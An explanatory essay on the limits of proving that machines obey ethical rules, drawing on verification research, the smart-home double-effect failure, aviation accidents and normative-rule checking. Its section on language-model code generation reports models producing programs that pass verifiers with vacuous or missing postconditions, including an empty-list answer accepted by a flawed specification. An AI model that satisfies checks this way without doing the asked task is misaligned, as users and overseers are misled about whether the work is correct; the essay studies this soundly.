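# Does proving that a machine obeys ethical rules show that it behaves ethically?

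## What does a proof of ethical compliance prove?

Machine ethics is the branch of computer science that studies systems which weigh ethical considerations when deciding what to do. Published examples include an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, a robot that steps between a person and a hazard, and a house that controls its own lights. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a classification by the philosopher James Moor to limit their discussion to machines that explicitly consider right and wrong when deciding. This excludes devices such as a fitness tracker, which may benefit its wearer without considering right and wrong. Even a machine that does consider them is not a full moral agent, because it cannot choose its own criteria of right and wrong. The people who develop or deploy it are therefore responsible for making sure that its reasoning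 is ethical.

Proof is one way to meet that duty. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces the practice of proving things about programs to Alan Turing, who proved a small program correct in 1948, and to John von Neumann. Over roughly the last decade, a few research groups have applied later versions of these methods to ethical rules. For some machines, they can now prove that the program obeys a stated set of rules in every situation included in their mathematical description of the machine. To judge whether the machine then behaves ethically, one also has to know exactly what the theorem covers.

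### Models, properties and proofs

A specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do. When engineers want a proof, they write the specification in formal logic so that a computer can work with it. They also need a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the steps between them. Verification means showing that the system, or the model of it, meets the specification. Validation means showing that the specification is the right one for the people and situations it will affect.

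Logicians write the result of a successful verification as M ⊨ φ, which means that the model M satisfies the property φ. The property is taken from the specification, for instance "the aircraft never lands on a public road while an empty field is available", and it must hold in every possible run of M. In model checking, the method Dennis and Fisher use, a program examines all of those runs. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases tried, model checking covers every case in the model. Engineers can also work deductively, by describing the system in a formula ψ and deriving φ from it by the rules of logic (⊢ ψ ⇒ φ). Both methods prove a relation between two descriptions that people wrote, one of the system and one of the property it should have.

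Formal verification works best on machines whose ethical rules are contained in one small, explicit component. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified the decision-making of such a component, a "governor" that predicts the likely outcomes of the available actions and removes the less ethical ones. Systems that learn their ethics from data are harder to verify, and Dennis and Fisher concede that formally verifying them may not currently be feasible. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) want to build machine-checkable ethical properties into the development of language models, but they call it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary model with current techniques.

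### An aircraft looks for somewhere to land

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved a theorem of this sort about a program that makes an autonomous system's high-level decisions, and tried it on an uncrewed aircraft. The program is a belief-desire-intention agent, which makes decisions using explicit records of what it treats as true, what its goals are and which plans it has adopted. A "belief" in this sense is an entry in the first of these records.

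An ethical policy specifies the agent's ethics. It consists of a finite set of ethical principles and an order that ranks how bad it is to violate each one. Dennis and Fisher write it as Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩. Each principle in 𝔼 has the form Eφ, which means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. The order is total, so any two principles can be compared, but it allows ties. When the agent has several plans, it favours those with the fewest and least serious violations.

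For an emergency landing, the researchers wrote down four principles: do not harm people (f₁), do not harm animals (f₂), do not damage self (f₃) and do not damage property (f₄). They ordered them f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where a greater principle is less bad to violate, so damage to property is the least serious offence and harm to people the most serious. The aircraft then had up to four places to land.

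| Landing option | Risk | Principle violated |
|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground | f₄, property |
| Field containing people | People | f₁, people |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure | f₄, property |
| Empty field | None | None |

Any of the four may or may not be available, which makes sixteen combinations, and Dennis and Fisher report that they checked the aircraft's behaviour for any combination. One can work out by hand what the policy requires. In eight of the sixteen the empty field is available and the aircraft must take it. In six more the empty field is missing but the road or the power-line field is there, and the aircraft must take one of those; where it has both, they tie, because each violates the property principle and nothing else. One combination leaves only the field with people in it. The agent has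 to select some plan in every situation, so the aircraft lands among the people. (The sixteenth combination contains nowhere to land at all.)

That landing among people is fully compatible with the theorem, because what the researchers proved is a comparison. Write q ≺ p to mean that the policy ranks plan q as ethically better than plan p. The property is then:

selected(p) ⇒ there is no available plan q such that q ≺ p

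In words, the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only when every available alternative is at least as bad under the policy. Dennis and colleagues write that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan", and the reference to beliefs is an important qualification. The result is substantial because it rules out a whole class of programming mistakes, such as a comparison written the wrong way round, or an odd combination of options in which the agent picks the road although the empty field was free. But the proof takes as given the agent's beliefs, the set of available plans and the policy's ranking of which plan is most ethical.

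### What has to be true for the proof to matter

In the theorem, "available" plans are only those that another component gives the agent. If a disused runway lies two kilometres away and the planner never lists it, the aircraft may land on the public road and the theorem still holds. Whether the runway exists, whether the aircraft can reach it, and whether the planner would have found it are questions of fact.

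Each plan must also be labelled correctly, which takes both factual and ethical judgement. Landing in the field with power lines is labelled as a violation of the property principle alone, although Dennis and Fisher note that the objects on the ground there could include other aircraft. A good enough camera could establish whether anybody is sitting in one of them. But suppose the landing brings down the lines and cuts the electricity to a village where a resident depends on a ventilator. Someone has to decide whether that counts as harm to property or to people, which a camera cannot determine. The agent can count violations only after someone has defined "harm", and whoever defines it makes an ethical decision, often without noticing.

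Dennis and Fisher describe an experiment in which a robot predicted that a person was walking towards danger, proposed points at which it could intercept them, simulated the outcome of each, and ranked the proposals by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. In order of priority, the laws require a robot not to harm a human or allow harm through inaction, to obey orders, and to protect itself. To verify the ranking, the researchers removed everything except the governor. They gave it two or three candidate tasks and every possible combination of annotations for which task in each pair was better under each law, or whether the two were equal. They showed that whenever the governor selected a task that broke the third law, all the other tasks broke the first or the second. Because the check covers every annotation, true or false, it does not show whether the simulator would annotate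 a real situation accurately.

Drechsler and Plump describe the same gap in a case where people could dispute the label itself. Their program ranks an assistant that lays out the facts above one that applies misleading emotional pressure, because the second violates the properties for autonomy and non-manipulation. The program relies on another layer to translate the conversation into symbols and supply a yes-or-no value for manipulation. If that layer labels a manipulative message harmless, a formally correct decision will still be inappropriate. They write that the proof obligation does not cover such errors, just as it does not cover errors in the model against which an engineer verifies a hardware design.

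The model must match the world in other respects too. The wind has to behave roughly as modeled, an empty field has to stay empty until the aircraft reaches it, and the physical computer has to execute the program as written. These are factual matters, and engineers can investigate them by ordinary means such as flight tests, inspections and maintenance records, though none of these gives certainty.

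The proof takes its definition of "most ethical" from the people who wrote the four principles. They ranked the principles and chose how to combine the number of violations with their gravity, which is a moral choice though it looks technical. If the principles, the ranking or the method is wrong, the theorem guarantees that the aircraft will reliably do the wrong thing. Flight testing cannot settle whether damage to the aircraft is less serious than harm to an animal unless somebody has already decided which test outcomes would count as bad.

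### An older dispute about correct programs

Software engineers distinguished validation from verification long before anyone applied the distinction to ethics. The usual source is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* takes from it the question "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. The distinction had practical importance for Barry Boehm, who worked for the American defence contractor TRW. In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983), he reported from projects at TRW and IBM that on large projects mistakes in requirements and design outnumber mistakes in the code, and that a mistake costs more the later someone finds it.

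His remedy for vague requirements was to make them testable. "Real-time response to status queries" becomes an answer within two seconds for one type of query and ten seconds for another. In the same way, "do not harm people" becomes a marker on a landing site. A customer can say whether two seconds is fast enough, but the person standing in the field below the aircraft is not a customer, and nobody has asked them. Validating ethical rules therefore needs some reference other than the buyer's wishes. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews one proposal, an "ethical Turing test" by Arkoudas and colleagues, which gives a machine and an ethicist the same dilemma and compares their choices.

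The philosophical case against reading too much into proofs goes back to Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper prepared for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. It begins with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The officers doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the alarm and concluded that there was no reason to think so. A program works on a model of the world, and a proof concerns the relation between the program and the model. Smith held that there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world. The designers had left the moon out of the model, so the specification would have omitted it too.

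Smith's second, simpler example does not involve the outside world. Someone wants a program that splits a number C into two factors, so they specify that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. They write the program, prove that it meets the specification, and give it 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification did not express what its author wanted. They add that neither factor may be 1, but a new program can then return −1 and −14. Smith argued that such a proof establishes only that two formal descriptions agree, and he wanted his profession to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought it was useful to attempt a proof, because doing so forces people to spell out their model, and they often find errors on the way.

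Both of Smith's gaps reappear in the aircraft. An undetected person in the "empty" field corresponds to the moonrise, and a principle that leaves out something its author cares about corresponds to the 1 and the 14. Smith also raised the question of whose intention counts, which is hardly noticeable in arithmetic but central in ethics. In his example, the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and a technician eventually writes code to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The code may do exactly what the technician intended without serving what the people wanted.

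Three years later, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that the notion of program verification rests on an equivocation. Deduction can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but it cannot by itself guarantee anything about a program running on a machine, which is a physical, causal process. He concluded that complete and reliable verification of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

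Ten verification researchers answered Fetzer in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that he had attacked a straw man, because the field did not claim an absolute guarantee about how physical hardware behaves, and its technical papers stated the limits carefully. They aimed to produce trustworthy systems, and developers would be willing to take public responsibility for the consequences. Fetzer replied that he had never called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, a belief he ascribed to two founders of the field, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is never conclusive.

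By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Nobody in the exchange argued that a proof shows a deployed system will do what people need. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later wrote in the same magazine, in a column that egdaylight quotes, that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Smith had made a similar point in 1985.

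In *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) defends verification against the claim that it is impossible. Ladkin points out that verification always checks a program against some specification S, and that if S is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes one line. This refutes the unqualified claim of impossibility, but it also shows how little a proof can establish, because every program satisfies that S. The aircraft formalism allows a similarly empty proof, because each ethical policy contains, for technical reasons, one principle that nothing can violate. A policy with only that principle would rank all landing sites as equal, so any aircraft would provably choose the most ethical plan available.

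For ethical rules, Fetzer's objection is less worrying than Smith's. Processors do fail, but engineers can measure how often and add a spare. Smith described a gap between a specification and what its authors ought to have wanted, and neither better hardware nor a more powerful model checker narrows it.

### Three questions in one

"Does it behave ethically?" can mean at least three things. The most practical meaning is whether the system acts acceptably in the situations it actually meets, by standards that its makers can defend to the people affected. We can call this ethical adequacy. The question can also mean whether the principles and their order are right, or whether the machine does the right thing because it is right rather than merely because its program happens to produce that output. This third question matters for how far one may trust a system outside the conditions in which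 anyone has checked it. Otherwise it is a question about moral agency, and Dennis and Fisher set it aside when they place responsibility with developers.

Good rules don't guarantee good conduct, and good conduct doesn't show that the rules are good. An aircraft with an excellent policy will land on picnickers if its camera misses them. An aircraft with a poor policy may fly for years without incident because it never meets the situations that would expose the flaws. The landing scenario illustrates the second possibility. None of its four options endangers an animal or the aircraft, so one could swap the order of the principles protecting animals and the aircraft, or delete both, and the aircraft would behave identically in all sixteen combinations. The scenario tests only the policy's ranking of people above property.

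A proof of compliance does not directly establish either reading. It supports a conclusion about conduct only if the assumptions about options, labels, model and policy all hold, and it takes the rules as given. Dennis and Fisher, however, classify the aircraft check separately from the robot one, as an attempt to establish that the correct rules are in place, and compare it to validation. The researchers first decided what the aircraft ought to do in a given scenario, then used the model checker to see whether the policy produced that behaviour. This is a sensible use of the tool and can expose a bad rule, but the standard of comparison was the behaviour the researchers themselves wanted.

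Ideally, they write, one would prove that a system always does the right thing, but people disagree about what that is in many dilemmas, so nobody can state the property to be formalised. One can still prove that the system picks the least bad option according to a given theory. They say outright that they did not validate whether the ethical preferences of the robot with Asimov's laws matched the values of the people concerned. Drechsler and Plump write that a formal ethical model is no proof of "the correct ethics", that its guarantees hold relative to the chosen specification and world model, and that formal properties cannot determine which ethics a society ought to choose. They claim that the method makes a disagreement explicit. Two institutions can run the same reasoning engine with different priorities, and anyone can then inspect where their decisions diverge.

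Dennis and Fisher had a specific reason for these disclaimers. They had helped to build a smart home based on a respectable ethical theory, with rules that looked straightforward, but in a night-time fire the house would not evacuate the people inside.

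## How can a verified and approved system still do the wrong thing?

The smart home was an agent in Juno, a program that can apply different ethical theories to the same decision. The agent controlled the lights and could try to get people out of the house. If there was a fire at night, Dennis and Fisher wanted it to turn on the lights so that people could see, and to start an evacuation. The ethical reasoner classified doing both as impermissible. The developers had not fully grasped the consequences of the theory they had written down. Dennis and Fisher did not trace the failure to a programming mistake.

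### Five conditions for a permissible action

The theory was the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and covers actions with both good and bad consequences. A common example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it may also shorten the patient's life. The principle allows this if the doctor aims to relieve the pain and the shorter life is a side effect, but it does not allow the doctor to kill the patient to end the pain.

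To turn this into something a computer can check, the model gives actions and consequences a utility, a number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones. It also records which consequences each action intends. In words, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The utility of the action itself is zero or more.
2. Every consequence the action intends has a utility of zero or more.
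3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
4. No negative consequence is a causal means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that come about add up to more than zero.

The fourth condition needs a definition of "cause", and Juno uses a but-for test. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To apply the test, the program switches off the supposed cause, lets everything else run as before, and checks whether the effect disappears. By this test, a lamp causes people to see at midnight but not at noon, when they could have seen without it.

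Only the fifth condition involves weighing good against bad. The fourth depends on whether a bad thing led to a good one, regardless of the size of either.

### The house by day and by night

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the model. Four rules, which they call mechanisms, describe how the house works (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
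- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

The listing contains two utilities. Having the lights on scores −1 because it consumes resources, and people being safe scores +10. If we set every other utility to zero and assume that a fire means there is danger in the house, we can work out all eight cases by hand.

| Time | Action | Result in a fire | Total utility | Does something negative cause something positive? |
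|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | Neither | People stay in danger | 0 | No |
| Night | Lights only | People can see but stay | −1 | No |
| Night | Evacuation only | People cannot see, so they stay | 0 | No |
| Night | Both | People leave and are safe | +9 | Yes |
| Day | Neither | People stay in danger | 0 | No |
| Day | Lights only | People stay in danger | −1 | No |
| Day | Evacuation only | People leave and are safe | +10 | No |
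| Day | Both | People leave and are safe | +9 | No |

At night, doing both is the only option that saves anybody, and its total of +9 easily meets the fifth condition. But if the lights had been off, people could not have seen to leave and would not have been safe. The lights being on, which has negative utility, therefore caused something with positive utility, and the fourth condition forbids that. It would block the evacuation however small the lights' negative utility was, even if the value of safety rose from ten to ten million.

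The other three night-time options fail the fifth condition because none has a total above zero. Strictly, then, the house has no permissible option, not even standing idle. By day, the same pair of actions passes the fourth condition because people could have seen without the lamps, so a daytime test of the causal rule would not have exposed the problem.

### The listing has other faults

Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition, but the model as printed fails others too. It meets the first, because neither action has a utility of its own. It fails the second because, in the listing, the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, and that consequence scores −1. The action therefore has a negative intended consequence at any time of day, regardless of what causes what.

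The third condition causes a bigger problem because it requires a positive intended consequence, and no action has one. The listing includes only two intended consequences: the lights being on, with a utility of −1, and people leaving, which has no listed utility. Safety is worth ten points, but it isn't listed as an intended consequence of evacuation. So even an evacuation in daylight is impermissible.

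The words and the symbols also differ in small ways. The second condition's wording requires intended consequences to score at least zero, but its formula requires more than zero, which would exclude people leaving the house as well. The fourth condition's formula is stricter than its wording because it requires anything that a negative consequence causes to be negative too. A negative consequence that let people see, a neutral result, would violate it. The formal definition also allows only one action at a time, although the example depends on taking two together.

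These may be slips in the simplified listing. If the program itself contained the missing entries, the diagnosis of the fourth condition could be right for that program. The missing entries still matter for the repair, though. Dennis and Fisher report that Juno's developers could not agree on a satisfactory solution but were moving towards treating resource use as a consequence of the lights being on. In that version, the lights themselves score zero and a new consequence, "resources used", scores −1. Using resources does not help anyone see, so the negative consequence is no longer a means to the evacuation. The total is still +9, and the fourth condition now holds.

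A developer who made only this change and expected the house to work would be wrong again, because in the printed model it would not get anybody out. The third condition still fails until someone adds safety to the intended consequences of the evacuation. Someone also has to decide whether turning on the lights needs a good aim of its own or can share the evacuation's aim, and whether to follow the second condition's wording or its formula. None of these steps is hard.

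The repair has a deeper problem. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a bystander in front of it, and the modeller scores the bystander's death at −1 and the rescue at +5. If the modeller attaches the −1 to the collision that stops the trolley, the push violates the fourth condition. If the modeller instead makes the collision neutral and treats the death as a later consequence of it, the death causes nothing good, the total is +4, and the push can satisfy all five conditions. Most people who accept the principle of double effect expect it to forbid this push. The push could still fail the first condition, but only if someone had given the act of pushing a negative value.

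Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, the question of how closely a harm must be tied to the means before it counts as part of the means. The new description seems right for the lamp, because people need the light and have no use for the electricity bill, but in the bystander's case it looks like an excuse. The formal change is the same in both cases, and a modeller can't tell from the five conditions when it is legitimate.

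### Why approval would probably have missed it

Dennis and Fisher tell the story of the house to refute an argument made by some advocates of explicit ethical rules. These advocates think stakeholders can protect themselves against bad rules because the system states its values openly, so they can read the values and approve them as the right ones. On this view, the approved system is "correct by construction" and needs no further verification.

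Suppose the future residents read the model in plain English. They would read that using electricity for light is slightly bad because it uses resources, that people cannot find their way out in the dark, that people are safe from a fire once they have left, and that safety matters far more than electricity. They would also read that the house must never use something bad as a means to something good, which sounds like the kind of principle one would want a machine to have. Most of us would agree to every one of these statements, but together they imply that the house must leave the lights off in a fire at night. No resident would approve that conclusion, but it is not written in the model they read.

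Whatever follows from true statements is also true, but a person can sincerely approve of five statements and reject a sixth that they imply, because nobody works out everything that follows from what they believe. To find the fault here, a resident would have to think of a fire after dark, link the mechanisms in the right order, remember that the lights have a small cost, and apply a rule about causes. The number of cases also grows quickly, since each action or circumstance can be present or absent. Two actions and one circumstance give eight cases, and ten of each give more than a million, of which a person reading a list of rules will picture only a handful.

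Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed the fault, but they did not test this by having stakeholders read the model. Their best evidence is that they had years of practice with such systems and still did not see the problem when they wrote the rules. The fault came from a failure of foresight, not a disagreement about values, since developers and residents alike would want people to get out of a burning house.

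Dennis and Fisher accept that it might help if developers questioned stakeholders more thoroughly, but point out that this is not always possible. They imagine a system that learns its users' values over time and then represents them as explicit rules. The rules such a system will eventually follow do not exist yet at sign-off.

Asking people about situations would probably work better. A resident might miss the flaw in the principle of double effect but still be able to say at once what the house should do in a fire at night. Dennis and Fisher used this kind of check when they tried to verify that the house always chose to evacuate in a fire, day or night. The check depends on a person or a tool identifying the situation, and on asking the right people, but it at least shows the consequence to the person who has to approve it.

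### Faults outside the proof

The house was a research example with a handful of variables, but larger verified programs have failed in related ways. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay in agreement even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found sixteen bugs.

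| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | Chapar accepts a duplicate message and overwrites new data with old |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success although the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification does not require the server to carry out each request only once |

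Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the verified systems' computers use to reach agreement, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs specifically. They found twelve such bugs in one year of bug reports for four comparable unverified systems. They warn against comparing the total number of bugs, because the verified systems were research prototypes and the others were large products in daily use. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the part of the program they covered.

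The eleven bugs in the first row come from false assumptions. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a complete request, and that a write to disk would either finish or not happen, even in a crash. Chapar's algorithm was designed for a reliable network but ran on one that can lose and repeat messages. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang. In one case, code from the verified part of Verdi failed. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory, because the proof did not cover how much memory the function would use.

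The tool bugs are more alarming in principle because they can leave a developer with no valid proof at all. IronFleet's build tool would accept a program that asserted "false" if the prover crashed while checking it. The critical mistakes were in the code around each verifier's core, the part that reasons about proofs. The researchers do not report finding a fault in the core of any verifier.

The specification bug in IronFleet most resembles the smart home case. If a network delivers the instruction "add one to the counter" twice, users generally expect the counter to go up by one. IronFleet's program did remove duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn off duplicate removal, and the modified program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood linearizability,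 the correctness property, it did not include duplicate removal. They added a comment explaining this to the source code.

Neither side in that exchange was careless. Fonseca's team writes that the gap was not obvious to them at first either, though they were experts reading the specification to find its faults. A resident or patient who sees a rule set once, before signing it, seems unlikely to do better.

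A fault can also lie in what the model leaves out, as the 2017 Wi-Fi attack KRACK ("key reinstallation attack") shows. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. The phone installs the key after the third message. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point may resend the third one, and the phone would then install the same key again. This reset a counter meant to ensure that no two packets of data are encrypted the same way. By blocking and replaying messages, an attacker could force the reset and then work out what some of the packets contained. Because the weakness was in the standard itself, even devices that followed it correctly were likely to be vulnerable.

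Researchers had proved years earlier that the exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who the two parties are. Both properties held during the attack, because the attacker never learned the key or impersonated anyone in the exchange. The model behind the proofs had no step in which a device installs the key, so the proofs didn't cover what happens when a device installs it twice. The encryption method also had a security proof, and the weakness came from how the two verified parts interacted.

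A researcher discovered the attack while rereading familiar code and wondering what would happen if one function ran twice. Once other researchers had built a more detailed model that included the missing step, key installation, they could use formal methods to reproduce the attack and prove that certain countermeasures prevent it.

### When "on the ground" means two compressed legs

Such failures can kill people even when the software has no bugs. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes how a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway on 14 September 1993. Two of the 70 people aboard died, a pilot and a passenger.

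An airliner slows down using wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the A320's logic kept them locked until the aircraft was "on ground". The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each leg, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

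The crew expected a crosswind and sudden changes in the wind, so they came in fast and banked to the right. The right leg touched the wet runway 770 metres from its start, and the left leg came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots tried to brake during those nine seconds, but nothing happened because the logic required both legs to be on the runway. The alternative test, based on wheel speed, also required both legs, and the crew had no way to override the logic. The spoilers and reversers worked normally once the left leg was down, but by then only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

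The braking logic worked as specified, but the specification was at fault. It defined "on the ground" by conditions that are usually met when an aircraft lands but were not met in time during this landing. The definition also assumed that aircraft touch down in a particular way. As in the smart home, a sensible precaution blocked the action that was needed.

The logic was only one factor in the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation named the crew's decisions as the cause. The crew continued the landing with too much speed and a tailwind well above the limit, although they could still have climbed away and tried again. The report lists the design of the braking system and gaps in the operating manual as things that affected what the crew did. It describes no formal proof, so the case is evidence about correct behaviour under a flawed specification, but it doesn't count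 against verification itself. The crash could still have happened even if someone had proved that the spoilers stay locked until the on-ground conditions hold.

One recommendation was for the manufacturer to study whether crews could use spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting those conditions. An override might have helped in Warsaw, but a pilot could also use it by mistake in the air. The designers would have to decide whether that risk is worse than the risk of the lock stopping a crew from using them after landing.

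### Programs that prove too little

In these examples, people at least wrote the specifications and had some idea of what they wanted to require. Language models can now write the program, the specification and the proof together, and a verifier may accept the result even if the specification requires very little. The extreme case is Ladkin's specification that is equivalent to "true", which every program satisfies.

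Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often something similar happens. They reproduced an existing method for generating verified code with the model Claude Opus 4.7 and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny programmers use a postcondition to state what must be true of the result when a piece of code finishes. On a standard set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 attempts, or 99.1 percent. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition. Another 3.4 percent had one that did not refer to anything defined in the separate specification, and only 1.9 percent had one that did.

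For the programs without a postcondition, the verifier had still proved something, such as that the code terminates, but not that the code does what the user asked for. On two other sets of problems, the shares with proofs tied to the specification were 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

The 1.9 percent figure is not the share of correct programs. The prompt in the method under study supplied test cases and did not request postconditions. The verifier treated the test cases as assumptions, and the program checked them later, when it ran. A postcondition can also be meaningful without mentioning the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues fault the practice of reporting "verified" as a single number.

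Vempaty and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to specifications that exist but are wrong. They built their own system, which rejects any program whose proof does not refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust programming problems, 11.48 and 14.82 percent of the programs it accepted failed hidden tests. They treat this as a rough indicator, since a failed test does not prove that the specification was at fault. They illustrate the danger with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification is called "MaxCorrect" but accepts any result that is not negative, so the program passes verification even though it returns 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

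A subtler example appears in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which a language model receives a specification and has to write a program with a proof. One task was to sort a list and remove the duplicates. Its specification required the result to be in order and to satisfy this condition for every x:

x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)

Here l is the original list, and the formula is meant to require that the result contain everything in l exactly once. The model returned an empty list, whatever the input, and the proof checker accepted it. When the result is empty, no x is in it, so the left side of the equivalence is false. No x occurs in it exactly once, so the right side is false too. The two sides agree, and an empty list is always in order, so the formula holds. Because the counting requirement is inside the equivalence, a missing number makes both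 sides false instead of violating the formula. I suspect most readers would approve the formula at first sight.

Language models make similar omissions when they write the specification themselves. *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark for verifiable code, includes a case where a model had to state what a program may assume about its inputs. The task description gave several constraints, but the model wrote only "True", which allows any input. In another case, the description ruled out leading zeros in a number, but OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition that checked the digits and omitted that requirement.

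Ordinary tests catch many of these faults. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared generated specifications for 110 programs with expert solutions. Some programs passed verification but failed the tests that came with them, because their postconditions were weak or missing. The researchers then added negative tests, which state something false about the program and so should fail to verify. If the verifier accepted one, they reported the error to the model and asked it to try again. They tried this on four faulty specifications, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected them all. The method requires somebody to know the right answer for each test, which is easy for a sorted list but may be much harder for a rule about whom to protect first.

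## Which errors can be found by testing the rules themselves?

There is no list of correct answers for checking a rule about whom to protect first, but some faults in a set of such rules can be found without one. If one rule orders a robot to call an ambulance and another forbids the call during the same minutes, the robot has to break one of them, and nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that the rules need work. Other faults can be found only after somebody has stated what the robot must never do or what it is meant to do. A program can search for all of these faults before anyone builds the robot, because it examines only the rules.

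Much of this work concerns normative requirements, which are rules for a system derived from social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC) norms. Researchers have designed a small formal language for these rules that is close enough to English for lawyers and ethicists to use.

### When, then, unless

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. One of its rules is about the curtains:

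when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

Capitalized names are events, which happen at an instant. Lowercase names are measures, values the robot can read at any time, such as whether the person is underdressed. The rule has a trigger (the request), a response with a deadline, and a defeater, which is the "unless" clause that suspends or replaces what the rule requires. A defeater can have its own response, and more defeaters can follow it.

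When the resident is undressed, this rule only removes the robot's duty to open the curtains. It does not forbid the robot from opening them, though most people would probably read it as protecting the resident's privacy. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, explain the misreading with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A listener assumes that Ana won't attend if she is in Rome, yet the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may join remotely. In logic, "φ unless ψ" therefore means only ¬ψ → φ, so the rule applies if the exception does not hold. Rule writers need to state separately what should happen when the exception does hold, which they do with the words "in which case".

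The full curtain rule in Troquard and colleagues has two such clauses. In logic it becomes three statements:

- asked ∧ dressed → open the curtains
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep them closed ∧ explain why
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open the curtains

Somebody has decided here that a resident's severe distress matters more than being seen from the street. People can find that decision and dispute it.

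### Four flaws a solver can find

A program can search a set of rules for flaws only if what the rules permit is defined exactly. Feng and colleagues describe a run of the system as a series of moments, each with a clock time, the events that happen then and the value of every measure. They write ℒ(Rules) for the set of all runs in which the system obeys every rule. Their program, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and passes them to a solver, which either finds a run that satisfies all the formulas or proves that none exists.

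Rules conflict when the system cannot obey them all. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request from someone who is dressed, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. Then any request from someone who is dressed forces the robot to break a rule. Feng and colleagues call this a vacuous conflict, because no run that obeys every rule can trigger the first one. A situational conflict arises only after a particular sequence of events, which makes it much harder to spot.

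Redundancy is the mildest flaw. A rule is redundant if removing it would permit nothing new. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as it gets a request, and must open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. A further rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. A redundant rule can still cause trouble later, when somebody edits one of the rules and forgets the others.

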